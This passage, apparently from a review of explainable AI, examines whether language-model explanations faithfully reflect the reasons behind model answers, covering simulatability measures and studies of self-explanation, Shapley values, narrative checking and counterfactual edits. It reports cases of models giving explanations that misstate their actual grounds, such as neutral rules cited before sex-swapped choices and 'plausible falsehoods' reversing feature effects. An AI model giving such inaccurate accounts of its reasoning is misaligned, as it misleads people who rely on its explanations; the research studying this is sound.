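**Checking the answer.** A tenant who wants to leave early needs the clause that allows it, whether or not the target model used that clause. Checking can also expose a bad answer. Kunz and Kuhlmann asked a model for 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54, and it answered 0.8117, explaining that the two fractions add up to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 gives 0.8117. The fractions add up to about 0.20, and 0.7117 plus 0.54 is about 1.25, so anyone with a calculator can reject the explanation without knowing anything about the model. The correct total is about 0.74. But an explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing to a reader who is inattentive or lacks the knowledge to check it.

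**Learning the subject.** The most instructive explanation may be deliberately different from the process that produced the answer. To explain why 12 divided by 4 is 3, Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest imagining a pizza cut into 12 pieces and shared among four people. The person explaining probably just remembered the answer, but a child learns more from the pizza. The explanation still has to be correct, because learners usually cannot judge that themselves.

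A text-level explanation lets people dispute whether a decision was justified, but it doesn't reliably show them what to change. Suppose a housing association's model rejects an application, and an outside explainer cites the applicant's short rental history. If that is a bad ground for refusal, the applicant can say so. But if the model actually rejected the application because of a gap in employment, the applicant may spend weeks collecting references from former landlords, reapply and be rejected again. The explanation can also give an acceptable ground when the real one was unlawful. Because of these problems, some laws require decision-makers to disclose the reasons actually used.

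Liao and Vaughan distinguish a *functional* understanding of what a model can do from a *mechanistic* understanding of how it works. A text-level explanation does not directly describe either. It can be used to predict the model's answers well when the model happens to rely on the considerations a competent reader would cite, as model A does.

Developers trying to repair a model gain the least from text-level explanations. An explanation may help them notice that an answer lacks good support, but they then need to find the cause. Kunz and Kuhlmann think the uncertain relation between explanation and prediction is a particular problem for developers. They add that a developer may still learn something if a model's explanations consistently lack the desired reasoning. This applies when the model explains its own answers. If another model writes the explanations, the omission may reflect only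 that model's habits.

The view is therefore strong for a reader who has the source text and cares about the subject of a single answer, but weak for a reader with a question about the model. The same person may be both, as when a doctor who checks one diagnosis against the scan later wants to know whether the software can be trusted on children.

### A good reason that the model never used

Donald Davidson's essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) contains the main objection, although it is about people. Many philosophers at the time held that a reason explains an act by making sense of it, not by causing it. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without having done it for that reason. For example, a manager might have good grounds to dismiss an employee for constant lateness and also want to give the job to a nephew. The lateness may justify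 the dismissal whatever the manager's motive was, but it explains the dismissal only if the manager acted on it. Davidson argued that the best account of this difference is that the reason that explains an act is the one that caused it.

The objection also applies to classifiers, even if they have no motives. The reviewer's praise for the acting is a good reason to label the review "positive", but it is not why model B gave that label. On Davidson's account, the outside explanation therefore justifies model B's answer without explaining why model B gave it. Davidson used "rationalization" to mean explaining an act by the reason for which the person did it, which he regarded as a kind of causal explanation. A rationalisation in Ehsan and colleagues' sense need not identify what caused the act or answer.

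Removing the praise but keeping the word "excellent" leaves model B's answer unchanged, while removing the word but keeping the praise reverses it. A defender of the explanation that names the praise might argue that there is no fact about which reason a neural network acted on, only patterns of behaviour that an observer can describe in several ways. Even someone who accepts this has to prefer the explanation that names the word, because it fits how the model behaves in both tests.

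### Justifications labelled as justifications

The better reply is to concede Davidson's point and change the wording, much as Sarkar proposes that chatbots label their arguments as arguments. "The model answered 'positive' because the reviewer praises the acting" becomes "These passages support the answer 'positive'". The new sentence makes no claim about the model, so it cannot be unfaithful to the model. It can still be wrong about the review, but a reader who has the review can check.

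The bird research suggests checking whether the cited evidence is in the source and whether it favours this answer over the alternatives. A justification can pass both checks and still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose an explainer cites clause 14 of a lease, which lets tenants leave after six months, but does not mention clause 52, which removes that right from anyone who accepted a discounted rent. A tenant with a discount will find that clause 14 matches the explanation, but the answer will still be wrong. Selectivity is useful in conversation because the listener trusts the speaker to mention whatever matters most. An explainer that looks for support for a given answer need not do this unless its instructions require it, for example by also asking for the best evidence against the answer.

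*From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper by Herrewijnen and colleagues, is the most developed recent defence of treating model-written explanations as arguments. The paper describes self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful, and proposes judging them by their *actionability*, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. In medicine, for example, a language model could present the clinical evidence for and against several possible diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Developers could enforce this by restricting the model to arguments. Different models could also argue for different positions, so that people hear more considerations before deciding.

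In another role, the model translates the output of a more faithful but technical explanation method into ordinary language. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that the model may omit findings, overinterpret them or invent causes, and they recommend a verification step. They present a research agenda and no experiment, so studies of readers would have to test whether these uses improve decisions.

The paper makes two claims that are in tension. It says people should evaluate self-explanations as arguments, not treat them as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. It also says actionability depends on faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The second claim is too strong for the paper's own medical example. If a model points to a shadow on a scan and the doctor confirms that the shadow is there and indicates pneumonia, the doctor can prescribe treatment even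 if the model relied on the hospital's name in the corner of the image. But the doctor cannot safely trust the model with the next scan. The claim does hold for the auditing and debugging that the paper also discusses, where the action is directed at the model.

Although the paper is about self-explanations, its case for arguments applies at least as well to explanations written by another model. The strength of an argument about a scan depends on the scan and on medical knowledge, not on which model wrote it. Text from another model is also easier to present honestly as a second opinion on the evidence, unless the interface prints it under the heading "Why the model gave this answer".

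## Whether explanations help predict the model, and whether a model explains itself better

A third view, which sets aside the dispute over reasons and causes, is that an explanation of one answer is good to the extent that it helps a reader predict the target model's other answers. By this standard, the usual explanation of the film review is fairly good if model A gave the answer and poor if model B did. Researchers call this predictive value *simulatability*, because the reader has to simulate the model. They can measure it by running the target on new inputs and counting how many of its answers the reader predicted correctly.

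### Predicting the same answer, then the next one

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had an observer predict a model's answer from the input and the explanation. The observer was usually another language model standing in for a person. Its accuracy alone says little about the explanation, since it may guess the answer from the input. They therefore subtracted what it could do without the explanation:

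gain = (1 if the observer is right with the explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is right without the explanation, otherwise 0)

An explanation can also raise accuracy simply by giving the answer away, as in "the review is positive because the acting is good". By their estimate, 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset and 97% in another did this. They called it *leakage*, and sorted explanations by whether the observer could name the answer from the explanation alone. The final score weights the two groups equally:

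LAS = ½ × (average gain among leaking explanations + average gain among the others)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and have an average gain of 0.5, while the other 10 have no gain. The ordinary average is 0.45, but the leakage-adjusted score is 0.25.

Asking people to predict the model's answer to a different input avoids much of this problem. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether people could use an explanation to predict the model's answers to *counterfactual inputs*, which are changed versions of the original. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. This explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, and GPT-4 said it was not.

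Chen and colleagues told their readers to infer an answer only if the explanation implied one, and defined two scores:

- *Precision* is the share of those inferences that match the model's actual answers. If an explanation implies answers to six new questions and the model gives five of them, precision is 5/6, or 83%.
- *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the questions to which the explanation implies an answer. "Humans do not eat meat" covers more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork", so it is more general.

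On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for random guessing. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.02, although the raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make them more predictive.

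These precision scores lack a baseline measured without explanations. Someone who knows that GPT-4 is usually right could predict many of its answers by working out the correct ones, so the explanations may contribute little to the 80% score.

### An early test that found no benefit

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) designed the *ALMANACS* benchmark so that knowledge of the subject would not be mistaken for knowledge of the model. They point out that a calculus textbook would help someone predict the answers of a model that is good at calculus, although the textbook contains nothing about the model. Their questions therefore had no objectively correct answers. The questions covered 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, and described unusual situations that different models judged differently.

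The targets were two small open models, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). GPT-4 was the predictor. For each new question, it saw ten similar questions with the target's answers, either alone or with explanations, and estimated the probability that the target would say "yes". The researchers scored the estimates by *KL divergence*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero for a perfect prediction.

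Without explanations, the average score was 0.10 for one target and 0.08 for the other. With the targets' own written rationales, it was 0.10 for both. Two kinds of feature attribution and a method that showed contrasting examples did no better overall. The predictor could use a good explanation. When the target was a simple artificial model, a vague but true description of it reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and one that included its exact weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten people who made the same kind of predictions also didn't clearly benefit overall from any type of explanation, though rationales helped them on hiring decisions.

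This null result is limited in scope, because small models may explain themselves poorly, and a predictor that has seen ten of the target's answers has less to learn from an explanation than one that has seen only one.

### Predicting answers about patients, employees and dilemmas

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, with 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers. Six datasets contained records about people, from which the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, high income, whether an employee would leave, or whether a bank customer would open a deposit. The seventh, Moral Machines, asked which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

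The test had four steps:

1. The target answered a question and explained its answer, including a list of the most important factors.
2. The researchers chose a counterfactual input. For the six sets of records this was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. A predictor model saw the first question, the target's answer and the counterfactual, and predicted the target's answer to the counterfactual. It did this once without the explanation and once with it.
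4. The target answered the counterfactual, which showed whether each prediction was right.

The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each dataset, and five predictor models. Using real records avoided nonsensical cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The researchers randomly varied whether the target model explained itself before or after answering, so the results combine post-hoc explanations with explanations that could have influenced the answer.

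Their measure, *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, accuracy has risen by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so NSG is 9/30, or 30%. A score of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

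All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. These are six of them:

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
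| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently explain themselves better. The subject mattered more than model size. Averaged over the models, NSG was 43% on diabetes and only 6% on Moral Machines, where some models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% there, so predictors would have done better without its explanations. ALMANACS also used questions without correct answers, which may be another reason for its null result.

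The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue and explained that a car should not actively swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, both models chose to swerve.

The researchers call these cases "highly misleading", which is a little strong. Their definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, so it includes explanations that merely failed to correct a mistake. Some of the errors also reflect randomness in the target. Qwen 3 32B sometimes answers the same question differently, so even a predictor that always predicted the model's most common answer would have reached an NSG of only 78%, though that is still far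 above the actual 36%.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

Positive scores do not show that the explanations contain anything specific to the target, because a clear account of the risk factors for heart disease, for example, might help a predictor regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each target's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used at most three models from each family and excluded predictors related to the target or to the model that wrote the explanation.

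| Target family | NSG with the target's own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |

The last column is the second score divided by the first (for GPT-5 models, 31.7/35.9 = 0.88). The target's own explanation scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG before rounding. Since predictors were right about 71% of the time without an explanation, this means 5 to 12 more correct predictions per 1,000.

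Other versions of the comparison give a wider range, with outside explanations keeping between 72% and 97% of the gain. The 72% figure is an imprecise estimate for GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, when explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced its own.

One case shows how a model's own explanation can help. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired saleswoman on a low salary would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently she had joined, while Sonnet 4.5's emphasised that she had a degree but was still in a badly paid entry-level job. In the counterfactual, she had worked there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they read its own explanation, and got it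 wrong when they read the other model's.

In this experiment, each outside model answered the question itself and explained its own answer, and the researchers then presented that explanation as if it explained the target's answer. Ordinarily, an outside model is asked to explain the target's answer directly, and such an explanation could do better or worse than the ones tested here. It could do better because a model that knows it is explaining another model's answer could consider how that model usually behaves, or list several possible grounds. It could do worse if the outside model would have answered differently and has to defend an answer it rejects. Models that agree on an answer may weigh the evidence in similar ways, so their explanations probably fit the target better. The 88% to 95% is therefore the share of the gain that remains when explanations are swapped between models that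 agree.

### General knowledge or self-knowledge

One possible reading of the table is that any competent reader of the case could provide most of what makes these explanations useful. This is consistent with the argument that an explainer with only the input and the answer gives an ideal reader no new evidence about the target, because the predictors were far from ideal. Without explanations, they often expected the answer to change when it did not. The predictor gpt-oss-20b made this mistake in 35% of the cases where the target's answer stayed the same, and in 18% once it had the target's explanation. A sensible account of what matters in a case may correct such errors even if it comes from another model.

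The better predictors also gained less. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations, and with them achieved just under a quarter of the possible improvement, compared with about a third for the three weaker predictors. Much of what the explanations supplied may therefore have been knowledge that the stronger predictors already had.

Mayne and colleagues emphasise the other reading, that models have some privileged access to how they decide. The advantage of self-explanation was small, but it appeared in all five families. It may come partly from the hidden reasoning that many models write before they answer and can consult when they explain themselves. Hidden reasoning can't explain all of the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models don't use it and still had an advantage.

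However, a model could have this advantage without observing how it reached the answer. The same network writes the explanation and answers the next question, so both reflect its general opinions about the subject. If Sonnet 4.5 tends to treat low pay as the main reason people resign, it will probably mention pay in its explanation and give weight to pay in the next case. Researchers could test this by giving a model an answer, telling it that another model wrote it, and asking for an explanation. If that explanation predicted the model's own later answers as well as its ordinary explanations do, general opinions would be enough to account for the advantage.

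### The comparison with people

Nisbett and Wilson made a similar comparison with people. In their job-applicant experiment, observers' guesses about what had influenced the ratings were about as accurate as the participants' own reports.

As in Nisbett and Wilson's study, outsiders came close in Mayne and colleagues' study, but the models kept a small advantage. Nisbett and Wilson compared reports with the true effect of each detail on people's ratings, averaged over a group. Mayne and colleagues instead measured how well an explanation predicts one model's next answer, so an individual habit is more likely to affect the result.

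The objection that *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* raised against the psychological study also applies to the models. If a model diagnoses heart disease from chest pain and age, an accurate self-explanation will closely match a good outside one. So although outside explanations keep about nine-tenths of the gain, this does not show that nine-tenths of a self-explanation is guesswork. The informative cases are those where the model relied on something unusual, and an average over ordinary records includes few of them.

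### When people make the predictions

All five of Mayne and colleagues' predictors were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 volunteers. They saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5% by Mayne and colleagues' formula. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

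In the same study, explanations helped language models far more, raising accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge model and 15 for a stronger one. Those figures may exaggerate the benefit, because the judges first decided whether they could infer an answer, and an explanation may have made them more willing to guess. On the questions that people also answered, a judge model's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found GPT-4 to be a better substitute for people. It agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but on a more restricted task in which readers inferred only what an explanation implied.

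The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations help when they state a criterion that people can apply directly to the new question. But a persuasive detail could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The study is small, but it is a reason not to assume that explanations that help a language model predict will help a person as much.

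### Attributions, rationales and reasoning

Hong and Roth's later study of feature attributions used the same kind of test to compare explanations from different sources. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table gives the increase in how often its prediction exactly matched the model's answer.

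| Explanation the predictor received | Gain across the three targets (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The target's reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The target's post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| An attribution that a language model had rewritten as a fluent sentence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The words with the highest attribution, quoted in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

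Fluent prose did not in itself make explanations more useful for predicting the target model's answers. A stiffly worded template that quoted the most influential sentence helped much more than either a fluent rewrite of the attribution or the target model's own justification after the fact.

The success of written reasoning is harder to interpret, because reasoning about one question can contain the answer to the next. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the second question was when that office was founded. This is close to the leakage that Hase and colleagues tried to control for. One model's reasoning also helped predict other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2, about three-quarters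 as much. Hong and Roth concluded that most of the benefit came from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

Other tests don't show this advantage for reasoning. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between reasoning and post-hoc explanations, and neither did Hong and Roth in the study with volunteers. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanation shown to the user was more predictive than the hidden reasoning, though the reasoning was more than five times as long. How the types of explanation rank seems to depend heavily on which new questions the predictor must answer.

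### Whether prediction is enough for faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues start from the premise that reading a faithful explanation should improve an observer's predictions. Under this premise, predictive value is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. But they also describe an NSG of 1 as "perfectly faithful", which treats the two as equivalent. Hong and Roth more cautiously state that an explanation can improve predictions without being a faithful account of the model's decision process.

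The swapped explanations support the cautious position. If NSG measured only faithfulness, Claude's explanation of its own answer would be almost as faithful to GPT-5 as GPT-5's own explanation. That may be true when both models weighed the same symptoms in the same way, but the score would look the same if the predictor had merely learned something about heart disease from the text. The difference in score between a model's own explanation and a swapped one is better evidence of information specific to that model, and that difference is 2 to 4 points, not 11 to 37.

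Rudin's objection to imitations of black boxes also applies here. An explanation can predict well but name the wrong feature, if that feature is closely related to the one the model used. Drawing the counterfactuals from real records keeps the test questions realistic but does not remove this problem, because real records contain few cases where one of two closely related features varies without the other.

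A failed prediction does not prove that an explanation was unfaithful, either. Chen and colleagues note that a complete list of a model's parameters is a perfectly faithful description that no person could use to predict anything. A reader may also lack a fact that the model relies on. If a model truthfully explains that it compares objects by weight, a reader can predict its next comparison only by knowing its estimates of the objects' weights. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it had chosen arbitrarily because sex should not matter. If that was true, nobody could have predicted its next choice, and the test could not have shown that the explanation was honest.

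A prediction test is most useful for finding explanations that fail on a particular question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a never-married white woman who worked as an executive manager earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation discussed her occupation, hours, age, education and the pay gap between men and women, but not her race or marital status. When the record described a black, divorced woman instead, with everything else unchanged, the model predicted that she earned less. Across the income dataset, changes of race were not associated with more misleading explanations than other changes, so this case does not establish a pattern. Because race and marital status changed together, an auditor would have to change them one at a time and run the model again to find out which one changed the answer.

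## Giving the explainer evidence about the model's behaviour

An auditor can change race and marital status one at a time in a record and run the target model on each new version, which shows things about the model that the original record doesn't reveal. An explainer model can use such evidence too, even if outsiders can only send the target inputs and read its answers. Researchers have given explainers sets of inputs and answers, and tables of feature attributions. They have also had language models write the altered inputs for experiments on the target. Whether an explanation based on this evidence is true depends on how much the evidence reveals about the target and how accurately the explainer reports it.

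### Finding a pattern in the target's answers

*In-Context Explainers* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to have a language model work out what drives another model's predictions. The targets included small classifiers that predicted, for example, whether a blood donor would give again or whether a defendant on bail would commit a violent crime. For each prediction, the researchers made many copies of the input with small random changes, ran the target on them and gave GPT-4 the results for 16 of them. They then asked GPT-4 to name the features that mattered most.

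The prompt identified the features only by letters. GPT-4 could see that A was 0.430 and the output was 0, but not whether A stood for age or for the number of past arrests. It therefore couldn't fall back on common beliefs about what predicts crime, as an explainer that sees only a case and an answer can. Kroeger and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt:

- The plain prompt told GPT-4 to think about the question and then rank the features.
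- The guided prompt told it to rate each feature in turn from 0 to 100, and to place it in a running ranking before going on to the next.
- The imitation prompt gave it inputs and predictions along with rankings from an existing attribution method, and asked it to rank the features for a new input.

Some of the targets were logistic regression models, which give each feature a fixed weight, so the researchers could check GPT-4's rankings against the weights. With the guided prompt, GPT-4's top features matched the most heavily weighted ones 88% of the time for blood donors and 76% for defendants, compared with 50% and 31% for random rankings. LIME, an established method that fits a simple linear model to altered copies of one input, matched 100% of the time on both datasets. With only 16 copies, LIME did about as well as GPT-4 on average.

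GPT-4 also made mistakes that a statistical procedure would not. When several features mattered about equally, it tended to list them alphabetically, and with the plain prompt it identified the top feature for defendants only 1% of the time. Giving it many more examples made its rankings worse, but did not have that effect on LIME's.

With the imitation prompt, GPT-4 needed as few as four examples to produce rankings about as accurate as those of the methods it was copying. This task was easy when the model being explained was a logistic regression. A method that recovers the weights gives the same ranking for every input, so GPT-4 only had to repeat the ranking in its examples.

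Kroeger and colleagues also tried sentiment classifiers, showing GPT-4 which words they had removed from a review and how the classification changed. For Amazon reviews, removing the words GPT-4 picked as most important changed the classifier's predicted probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.30 for random words and 0.43 for words chosen by LIME. But GPT-4 could read the words in this experiment, so some of its success may have come from simply picking words that usually express an opinion.

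Sixteen altered copies of the film review would probably show that model B relies on "excellent", but not that model C, unlike model B, makes an exception for long reviews. A ranking of words also doesn't show how the target model combines them.

### Shapley values

Researchers can compute feature attributions first and ask the explainer to put them into words, so that it doesn't have to find the pattern itself. SHAP, the most widely used method for tables of data, relies on the *Shapley value*, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that feature becomes available, averaged over every order in which the features could become available.

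Suppose a model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, using only income and debt:

| What the model knows | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither income nor debt | 0.40 |
| Income only | 0.55 |
| Debt only | 0.30 |
| Income and debt | 0.50 |

With two features there are two possible orders. If income comes first, it raises the output from 0.40 to 0.55, a change of +0.15. If it comes second, it raises the output from 0.30 to 0.50, a change of +0.20. Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

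income: ½ × (0.15 + 0.20) = +0.175

Debt lowers the output by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.05 if it comes second:

debt: ½ × (−0.10 − 0.05) = −0.075

The two values sum to 0.10, the difference between the output with both features (0.50) and with neither (0.40). Shapley values always sum to the difference between a starting point and the prediction.

Most models need a value for every feature, so somebody has to decide what the output "without income" means. A common choice is to average the model's output over the incomes of other people. A different choice can give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

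### Checking sentences against the numbers

A loan applicant is unlikely to know what "+0.175" means, so researchers use language models to turn these tables into prose. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) did this for 100 predictions, such as whether a student would pass an exam or a patient would have a stroke. ("XAI" stands for "explainable AI".) The targets were random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. The explainer received a table with each feature's Shapley value, actual value and average value. It had to explain the prediction in at most ten sentences, covering the four features with the largest Shapley values.

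He and Martens checked and corrected each explanation in three steps:

1. A language model read the explanation and extracted three facts about each feature: its rank in importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and its value.
2. An ordinary computer program compared these with the table and listed the mismatches.
3. The explainer received the list and revised its text.

One explanation of a student's result contained all three kinds of error. It listed the student's value for going out as five when the table had four, described weekend drinking as an advantage when its Shapley value was negative, and reversed the order of importance of going out and past failures.

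The researchers started with the worst of four batches of explanations, in which 30 of the 100 contained at least one error. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 had revised them twice, the check found errors in only three. In versions of the process where another model also commented on how smoothly the text read, 25 to 28 explanations still contained errors at the end. For example, following its advice to group similar features could put them in the wrong order of importance.

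The figure of three comes from the same check that guided the revisions, so an error that the extracting model overlooked would count as a success. He and Martens considered such oversights rare because an earlier validation study had found none. Their scoring also treats a missing value as correct, so an explanation can avoid an error about a student's absences by using "many" instead of a number.

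Explainers were particularly likely to go wrong when the table contradicted common sense. For one student, having no family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the explanation described it as a disadvantage. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) studied this kind of error on a larger scale. They had five language models use the three features with the largest Shapley values to explain 400 unfavourable predictions about loan applicants, employees, school students and law school applicants. The table below shows how often the explanations agreed with the Shapley tables.

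| Explainer model | Correct value | Correct sign | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five models copied values fairly reliably, but the two small ones got the sign wrong about a quarter of the time. In 86% of the sign errors, the explanation presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements *plausible falsehoods*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed 3% of the helpful features this way, while the small models misdescribed more than half.

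Some of the errors came from expectations about the subject. In the data on employees, one to five years' experience always made the prediction more favourable, but GPT-4o mini's explanations reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. In other cases the explainer seemed to make up a reason because the table contained none. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing, and two of the models described some of these strengths as risks, for instance by citing past difficulties in the records of students who had never failed a class.

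Nisbett and Wilson's observers made similar mistakes, but they had no access to the participants' reasoning. GPT-4o mini had the correct sign in its prompt and still wrote what it would have written without that information. Giving an explainer evidence about the target therefore doesn't ensure that the explanation depends on that evidence.

The errors also affected some groups more than others. Women in the employee data were twice as likely as men to have one to five years' experience. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the correct sign for the most important feature for only 37% of the women, compared with 70% of the men. Errors were also more common for employees aged 21 to 30. Relabelling them as older made almost no difference, which shows that the model was reacting to their experience and not to their age.

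An explanation can also agree with the table on every top feature and still contain a false claim about the target. The prompts stated that the classifiers had not used the person's sex, race, age or health where the data included them. When the data showed that a student was in poor health, GPT-4o mini often mentioned it, and nearly half of those mentions claimed that health affected the outcome. Checking only the features in the table would miss this claim. It would also miss omissions such as those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision. The explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with such a disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other features.

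### Agreement with the table and agreement with the model

Both studies measure how well an explanation agrees with a table of Shapley values. He and Martens state openly that this assumes the table is itself faithful to the target, and Van den Bulck and colleagues leave possible problems with the table for later research. Even a correctly computed table omits a good deal. Suppose a second lender's model produces these outputs:

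| What the model knows | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither income nor debt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Income only | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Debt only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Income and debt | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second model, income has a Shapley value of ½ × (0.30 + 0.05) = +0.175, and debt has one of ½ × (0.05 − 0.20) = −0.075. These are the same values as in the first model, although the two models treat debt very differently. In the first model, debt always lowers the estimate. In the second, debt raises the estimate slightly when the model isn't given the applicant's income, and lowers it sharply when the model is given it. An explainer given only the Shapley values has to describe both models in the same way. "Your debt counted against you" would pass every check, but it would mislead a reader about how the second model responds to debt.

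Measures of importance can also disagree because they capture different things. In experiments by Kroeger and colleagues, the features that SHAP ranked highest matched the largest weights of a logistic regression model only 21% of the time on data about credit card customers. A heavily weighted feature contributes almost nothing to a prediction if the customer's value is close to average, so the mismatch doesn't mean that SHAP failed. But calling a feature "the most influential" without saying in what sense could easily mislead a reader who wants to know what to change.

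Correct signs and ranks don't guarantee useful predictions either. In Hong and Roth's prediction tests, fluent rewrites of attributions were less useful than a stiff template, and He and Martens' checks would not detect whatever caused the difference.

### Changing the concepts that an explanation names

A more direct way to find out whether something mattered is to change it and run the target again. Language models make this much easier for ordinary text, where deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, used ChatGPT to edit restaurant reviews that other models had rated from one to five stars. The prompt told ChatGPT to change one concept, such as the quality of the service, and to keep others, such as the food, the same. "Excellent lobster and decor, but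 rude waiter" might become "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". If *x* is the original review, *x′* the edited one and *f* the target, the estimated effect of the change is

f(x′) − f(x).

The language model writes a test by editing the target's input instead of explaining the target's answer. The result comes from comparing the target's answers before and after the edit, so a persuasive explanation of the first answer cannot affect it, though an editing mistake can distort it.

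Gat and colleagues tested ChatGPT's edits on a dataset in which people had made the same changes by hand. They measured the distance between the effect estimated from ChatGPT's edit and the effect estimated from the human one. Across five target models and three distance measures, the average error was 0.30 when the prompt included a few examples. Comparing the original review with a randomly chosen review that had the desired property gave an error of 0.66. The best method of choosing a similar existing review had an error of 0.52, but was up to 1,000 times faster than generating a new one.

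Gat and colleagues also proposed a minimum standard, *order-faithfulness*, which requires that if a method ranks the effect of one change above that of another, the first change really has the larger effect on the target's output. They proved that explanations based on counterfactual edits always meet this standard, and that any method that only looks for patterns in existing data fails it in some situations, because something the researchers have not recorded may influence both the concept and the text. For example, if people who complain about noise also tend to write angrily, such a method may attribute the effect of the angry wording to the complaint about noise.

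The proof assumes that the edits behave, on average, like genuine changes to the concept. To make such edits, researchers need a *causal graph*, a diagram of which concepts influence which others. The graph determines what an edit should hold fixed and what it should allow to change. If the graph is wrong, the edits may change the wrong things.

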